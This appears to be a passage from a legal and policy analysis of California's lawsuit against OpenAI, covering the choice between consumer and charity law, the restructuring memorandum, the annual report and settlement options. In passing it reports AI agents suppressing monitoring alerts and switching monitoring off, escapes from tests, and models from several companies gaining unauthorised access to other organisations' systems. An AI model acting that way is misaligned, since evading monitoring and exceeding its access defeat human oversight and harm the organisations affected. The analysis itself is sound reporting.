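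Bonta and Jennings had taken a different position in September 2025, while they were still reviewing the restructuring. After several deaths connected with chatbots, they wrote in a joint letter that deploying AI safely was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that their offices would enforce this, according to Value the Markets' *California and Delaware AGs warn OpenAI over ChatGPT safety*.

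The mission could still become part of the lawsuit, because the Unfair Competition Law lets a state treat a breach of another law, such as a charity statute or SB 53, as an unlawful business practice. But Bonta had several reasons not to build his case on the mission.

The memorandum's terms deal mainly with who makes decisions, what they may consider and what OpenAI must tell the state. It contains no general promise to test models safely, so OpenAI could have kept every promise in it and still lost control of its agents.

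In a charity case, the state would also have had to prove what the directors knew and overcome the deference that judges give to boards. A case about misleading statements avoids both problems. According to the Associated Press, the evidence Bonta cites includes OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

Bonta may also have had a political reason not to accuse the Foundation's board of failing its mission, since doing so would have drawn attention to the agreement he had praised a year earlier. Nothing public shows that this influenced him, but a different attorney general might have found that case easier to bring.

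The ordinary laws Bonta chose apply to any AI company. The Florida Attorney General's Office had already sued OpenAI in June 2026, naming the same two corporations under that state's consumer law. OpenAI's claim that Bonta singled it out has some support, because Anthropic's and Meta's models have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, though Not for Private Gain considered OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious. If California won, it could bring a similar case against a rival with no written mission.

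So even a complete victory would not settle whether the mission binds OpenAI's board. The case could still produce useful evidence, because the state can demand the committee's papers and question its members under oath. If the papers or testimony showed that directors had ignored warnings, Bonta or his successor could later bring a charity case, because Bonta kept the right to do so.

EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of nonprofits, wants California to examine the mission now. In a request published by the Economic Security Project, it asks Bonta to assess whether the Foundation's governance and its compliance with the memorandum protect it against conflicts of interest. The coalition also wants an independent valuation of the Foundation's assets before any stock market listing. The lawsuit, as the state has framed it, would do neither. An attorney general with a small staff can reasonably deal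 with the most dangerous conduct first, using the law that makes it easiest to stop. But a listing could permanently change the Foundation's position, possibly before the court decides the case.

### The annual report and a possible settlement

OpenAI Group's public report on its progress toward the mission could answer some of the questions about the committee without a lawsuit. The memorandum requires one at least annually but sets no date. Since the restructuring had closed in late October 2025, Not for Private Gain wrote in September 2026 that the first was due soon. It asked OpenAI to use the report to explain:

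- what part the committee played in the decisions that led to the attack, and how it heard about earlier incidents;
- when the committee had delayed a model or required other safeguards;
- how much money and how many staff it had;
- whether it had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon;
- how directors on both boards handle conflicts between their duties, and whether the Foundation has its own lawyers.

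The memorandum does not require any of this. A report that listed the year's products and described them as progress might satisfy its wording, so any state signing a similar agreement in future should specify what the report must contain.

Bonta was still pressing his case on November 22, when he wrote in his newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. The state has yet to prove this, and many such cases settle before trial.

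A settlement could fix some of the memorandum's weaknesses. OpenAI could agree, in a court order, to report every escape to the committee within a day, give the committee its own technical staff, and get its written approval before restarting a test that had gone wrong. It could also agree to send the state the same reports, so that California would not depend on the committee to alert it. In return, OpenAI would probably ask the state to give up any other claims over the same events. If Bonta agreed without an exception for claims under charity law, he would lose the right to sue the Foundation's directors over what they knew in the summer of 2026.
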